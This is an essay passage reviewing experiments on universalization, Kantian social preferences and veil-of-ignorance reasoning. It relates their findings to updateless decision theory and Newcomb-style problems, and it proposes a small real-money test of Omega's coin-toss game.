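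The experiment does show how easily a person's choices vary. The chess player thought the most likely causes of his disagreement with himself were the time of day, the look of the browser window and not being in a real game. If these can change a chess move, they can probably also change whether someone cooperates, at least when she finds the decision close. Two people might accept the same theory of cooperation and still choose differently for reasons neither would notice.

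### "What if everybody did that?"

People often ask what would happen if everybody did the same, which doesn't require them to estimate how alike anyone is. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, call this *universalization*. Their version asks what would happen if everybody *felt free* to do it. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to.

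In one study, 608 people read about a lake where twenty holidaymakers fish. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use it. In one version of the story, none of the others are interested in the hook, and 76% of participants thought it acceptable for John to use it. In the other version, all of the others would like to use the hook but have decided not to because they want the fish to last, and only 44% thought it acceptable for John to use it.

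In both stories, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it is harmless and isn't a sign that others will follow. Levine and colleagues asked participants whether they accepted this and excluded those who didn't. Social projection therefore can't explain the result, and neither can the kind of evidential reasoning that might explain why people cooperate when they don't know what others will choose.

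A second study, with 250 people, tested whether participants were inferring a local rule from the other fishermen's restraint. This time the others all kept to traditional methods out of personal commitment and didn't know the fish might be in danger. When the story included a danger to the fish, 51% thought John could use the hook, compared with 93% when it said any number of people could use it without harm. The others behaved the same way in both stories, so participants must have been considering what would happen if more people used the hook.

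Fairness is harder to exclude, but universalization explains the whole set of results better than either of two ideas about fairness. The first is that participants object to John's benefiting from other people's restraint, which he does only if the fish are in danger. To find out whose interests mattered, Levine and colleagues changed the story so that John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If many people used it, the fish would die, but John's business wouldn't suffer. He no longer needs the others' restraint, yet 71% of participants approved when the fishermen had no interest in the oil and only 42% when they did. The second idea is that participants dislike his taking a liberty that others deny themselves, but he did that in the harmless version of the hook story too, and nearly everyone allowed it.

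Only a minority of people think this way, however. When 350 people judged John's act for several numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always approved and 18% always disapproved. The other 27% changed their answer, and their approval fell most sharply where enough people were interested to endanger the fish. Levine and colleagues also gave simpler stories to children aged four to eleven, such as one about taking a stone from a path. Of the 180 who judged two stories, 26 allowed the act only when nobody else wanted to do it, 11 allowed it only when everyone did, and the rest gave the same answer twice.

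Universalizing is closer to updateless choice than anything in the earlier experiments, because people who universalize evaluate a rule for everyone in John's position and ignore the known fact that the others will abstain. But the participants were judging John and had no fish of their own to give up. Someone who decided against using the hook because she universalized would have a moral reason of her own, whether or not the other fishermen approved.

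Other people's approval might matter more if people universalize by imagining what everyone would agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of such reasoning, groups universalization with *virtual bargaining*, in which people work out what they would settle on if they could negotiate. A fisherman who gave up the hook only because the others would have insisted that he do so in a negotiation might meet the endorsement criterion. Levine and colleagues say that their studies can't show whether people imagine such bargains.

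### Putting a number on the motive

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, looked for a similar motive among people playing for money. They call it Kantian, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. In its simplest form, a player with Kantian weight *k* values a strategy at

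(1 − k) × (the payoff she expects) + k × (the payoff she would get if the other player used the same strategy)

The full formula also allows for disliking being behind or ahead of the other player, and for returning kindness or unkindness.

In Tilburg, 136 participants each played 18 two-person games. Everyone had an equal chance of moving first or second and had to choose a move for each role. In one game, the first player could stop, which gave both players 30 points, or invest. If she invested, the second player could share, which gave each player 70, or keep 90 and leave her with 10. Another game was the same except that sharing gave each player 50.

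Suppose a woman would share if she moved second but is sure that the other player would keep the 90. If she moves first and invests, she expects to lose 20 points, whether sharing would have paid 50 or 70. If she is Kantian, she also considers what would happen if the other player were as willing to share as she is. By the formula, she invests in the 70-point game if *k* is above one-fifth, and in the 50-point game only if it is above one-third. If people's willingness to invest changes with a payoff they don't expect anyone to receive, this suggests a Kantian motive.

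Van Leeuwen and Alger could use this to separate Kantian motives from social projection because they also asked participants to predict what others would do, and paid them for accuracy. Any belief that others would choose as they did affects the first half of the formula. Random, anonymous pairing limited concern for reputation, and participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, which should have reduced confusion.

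For the 112 people whose choices gave usable estimates, the median Kantian weight was 0.10, which is too small on its own to make the woman invest in either game. Van Leeuwen and Alger also looked for the simplest formula that fitted each person well. That formula included a Kantian weight for 21 people and a dislike of being ahead for 77. For another 21, self-interest was enough.

They also used each person's choices in 17 games to predict their choice in the eighteenth. A formula with only dislike of inequality was right 55.2% of the time, and adding a Kantian weight raised this to 55.5%. Adding reciprocity instead raised it to 59.1%. The Kantian weight helped more in some models that treated people as averse to risk. Overall, the motive seems real but weak, and hard to detect in any one person.

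The Kantian player resembles someone who cares about a branch that did not happen, since both give weight to an outcome they don't expect. But she values that outcome for the payoff she would get. She could have a high Kantian weight and still be indifferent to what the other player wants.

### Not knowing which person you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a fair society as if from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Similarly, the self before Omega's coin toss doesn't know whether he will be the one who pays or the one who collects.

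*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with more than 6,000 people, on whether imagining such a position changes what people choose afterwards. Suppose one policy would save nine people out of ten and another would save only the tenth. Someone equally likely to be any of the ten would have a 90% chance of living under the first policy and a 10% chance under the second. Participants who had first reasoned this way were more likely to choose the option that would do the most good in a medical dilemma, in a dilemma about self-driving cars, and when making a real donation to one of two charities that differed in effectiveness.

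This design has much of what a test of the criterion needs, since it compares people who have consulted an imaginary, less informed self with people who haven't. Huang and colleagues rule out several simpler explanations, including that the exercise gets people to consider another person's perspective. But the exercise may have persuaded some participants that helping more people is fairer, which would give them a present reason to act on that belief. Others may have wanted to be consistent with the answer they had just given. In the donation study, choosing the more effective charity needn't have cost participants anything extra.

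A later experiment used a hypothetical choice that put people's own interests at stake. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked who should get a ventilator when hospitals don't have enough. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the young, but they reversed their view when asked what they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were young or old. The first study had 414 participants, and a second, with 1,276, confirmed the result. The studies show what older people would endorse if they didn't know their age, but not whether they would give up a ventilator for that reason when they do know it.

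Asking people about Newcomb's problem wouldn't settle the question either, because someone who takes one box may be following EDT. The transparent version would be a better test, because EDT gives no reason to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. But people can easily say they would leave the $1,000 when the money is imaginary.

An experimenter could get closer with a small, real version of Omega's game. She would first use a long questionnaire to predict, imperfectly, who would pay. She would then toss a coin for each person. On heads, she would explain the game and ask for $10. On tails, she would give $100 to anyone she had predicted would pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worthwhile if payers are more likely than refusers, by over ten percentage points, to have been predicted to pay. A comparison group would get the same request for $10 but be told that on tails she gave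 the $100 to people chosen at random.

If more people paid in the first group than in the second, the reward in the other branch would have influenced them. The experimenter would then have to find out why. Some might have misunderstood and expected their money back. Others might have wanted her to think well of them, which she could discourage by letting people pay or refuse in a sealed envelope. Still others might care about what would have happened on tails for its own sake. To fit the criterion, a person would have to understand that they would get nothing for the $10, not care about the tails outcome for its own sake, and pay anyway because the self who might have seen tails would want them to.
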